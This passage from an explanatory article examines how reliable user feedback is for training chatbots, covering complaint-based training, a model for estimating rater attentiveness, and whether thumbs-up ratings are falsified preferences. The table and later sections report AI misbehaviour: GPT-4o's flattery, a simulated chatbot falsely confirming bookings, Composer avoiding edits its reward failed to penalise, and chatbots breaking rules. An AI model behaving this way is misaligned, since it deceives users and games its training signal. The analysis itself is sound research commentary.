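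This is strong evidence that a true complaint contains useful information. It is weaker evidence about real complaints, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always right. In the researchers' test of 1,000 real conversations, reading the complaint raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But success meant doing what the complaint asked, which is easier for a model that has read it. The automated check for success also agreed only weakly with human judgment on these conversations.

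Biased judging probably doesn't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results either. They used the same judge for both tests, and its scores did show improvements on MT-Bench, though it may have missed more errors in responses to WildBench's harder requests. They suggest another explanation, that a model learns from complaints to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request is already clear.

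A complaint can also be valid but apply only to the user who made it. For example, when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the correction is useful for that request but doesn't show what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used software to remove complaints of this kind, and it kept only 48% of the complaints it examined.

The two studies are largely compatible on how to use ratings, because a specific complaint can help a model fix an answer, while praise may reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues used only complaints. They treated each answer that drew a complaint as rejected, then had the model read the complaint and write a new answer, which they treated as preferred. Training on these pairs raised one model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a larger model's from 55.1 to 58.3.

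### Finding the attentive users

Some users rate answers without reading them. Developers can test paid annotators with questions that have known answers, but users ask their own questions, so developers can't test them the same way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed estimating a user's attention from their choices between answers by a stronger and a weaker model, because attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often.

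Let *μ* be the probability that a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model's answer, and let *η* be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user then chooses the stronger model with probability

½ + *η*(*μ* − ½)

If *μ* is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it 54.8% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time.

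A user's choices alone aren't enough to estimate both how often an attentive user would pick the stronger model (*μ*) and how attentive this user is (*η*). A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference (*μ* = 60%, *η* = 1) or mostly inattentive to an obvious one (*μ* = 100%, *η* = 0.2). Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate *μ*. Their method then estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and combines this with each person's record. This reduces the influence of chance when a record is short, since someone who clicks at random could easily pick the stronger model in 30 of 50 pairs.

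Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They trained one model on all the choices and another on only the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers in a choice came from the same model, because attentive and inattentive users then look alike.

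The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may have unusual tastes. Someone who carefully reads both answers and prefers the weaker model's shorter ones would look inattentive, so the filter would remove a real minority preference. The filter also doesn't protect against flattery, which attentive readers may enjoy too.

A developer could adapt the idea to thumbs ratings by comparing how often each user approves answers from the two models. But an attentive user who is easily satisfied might approve nearly everything from both, and would look the same as someone who always presses thumbs up without reading.

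### Are these ratings falsified preferences?

For a thumbs up to count as preference falsification, three things have to be true. The user privately wants to reject the answer, believes that someone will see or infer the rating, and approves because of how that audience might react. The cases in this section mostly have simpler explanations:

| Case | Did the user privately want to reject it? | Was there an audience to please? | Simpler explanation |
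|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | No evidence | No evidence | Users enjoyed the answers |
| Pleasantries in Meta's chats | Unknown | Possibly the character | Users were rating the whole chat |
| False booking confirmations (simulated) | Not while they believed them | No | The chatbot misled the users |
| Edits that Composer avoided | No | No | The reward didn't count some failures |
| Praise for breaking the rules | No | The chatbot, but only to influence it | Users wanted more such answers |

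The ratings in Meta's chats come closest to falsification, in which people express approval they don't feel. The thumbs up is an emoji reaction to a character's message, much like one sent to a friend. A bored user might send it to end the chat politely. Comparing these reactions with ratings given on a separate screen would help show whether politeness plays a part.

The users who praised a chatbot for breaking its rules were trying to influence it to give them more of what they wanted. Their praise is closer to strategic voting, since they weren't hiding their preferences for fear of disapproval.

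In the booking scenario, the simulated user approves because the chatbot falsely said the trip was booked. A real person in that position would be approving by mistake, and would have no objection to hide until they learned the truth.

The evidence on GPT-4o is thinner. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users disliked the flattery but felt obliged to approve it. However, OpenAI doesn't report comparing ordinary ratings with more private ones, so we can't rule out that some users were being polite.

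Fear of being seen may have more effect on who rates than on how they rate. A user who worries that staff will read an embarrassing conversation can leave it unrated with no effort. This self-censorship affects *k* but doesn't produce false approvals.

### Liking an answer now and approving of it later

Even a sincere rating may not match what the user would want after thinking it over. Someone angry with a friend may enjoy a chatbot's agreement that the friend is selfish, and press thumbs up. A week later, they may wish the chatbot had asked for the other side of the story.

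Users' liking for an answer in the moment can explain the GPT-4o ratings, even if they felt no social pressure. It could also explain why Claude's users gave more positive ratings to conversations that might weaken their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that users sometimes prefer such conversations in the short term. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness as one reason user feedback is unreliable, since people often rate an answer before its harmful effects appear.

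How much people use a chatbot also doesn't establish what they want. Meta's A/B tests ran for seven days and measured how regularly and how much people used the characters. Someone may return every day because the chats do them good, or because they find it hard to stop.

A developer could measure users' considered preferences by asking them later, outside the original conversation, whether they still want that kind of answer. Asking more privately at the time of the original rating would show whether users had misstated their preferences, but not whether those preferences later changed. The delayed question works best when users have since learned something relevant, such as whether the advice worked.

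A later rating isn't always more reliable. People forget what they asked for, and they may blame good advice for a bad result that nobody could have foreseen. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice might praise the advice that day, regret following it after a month without work, and be glad they followed it a year later.
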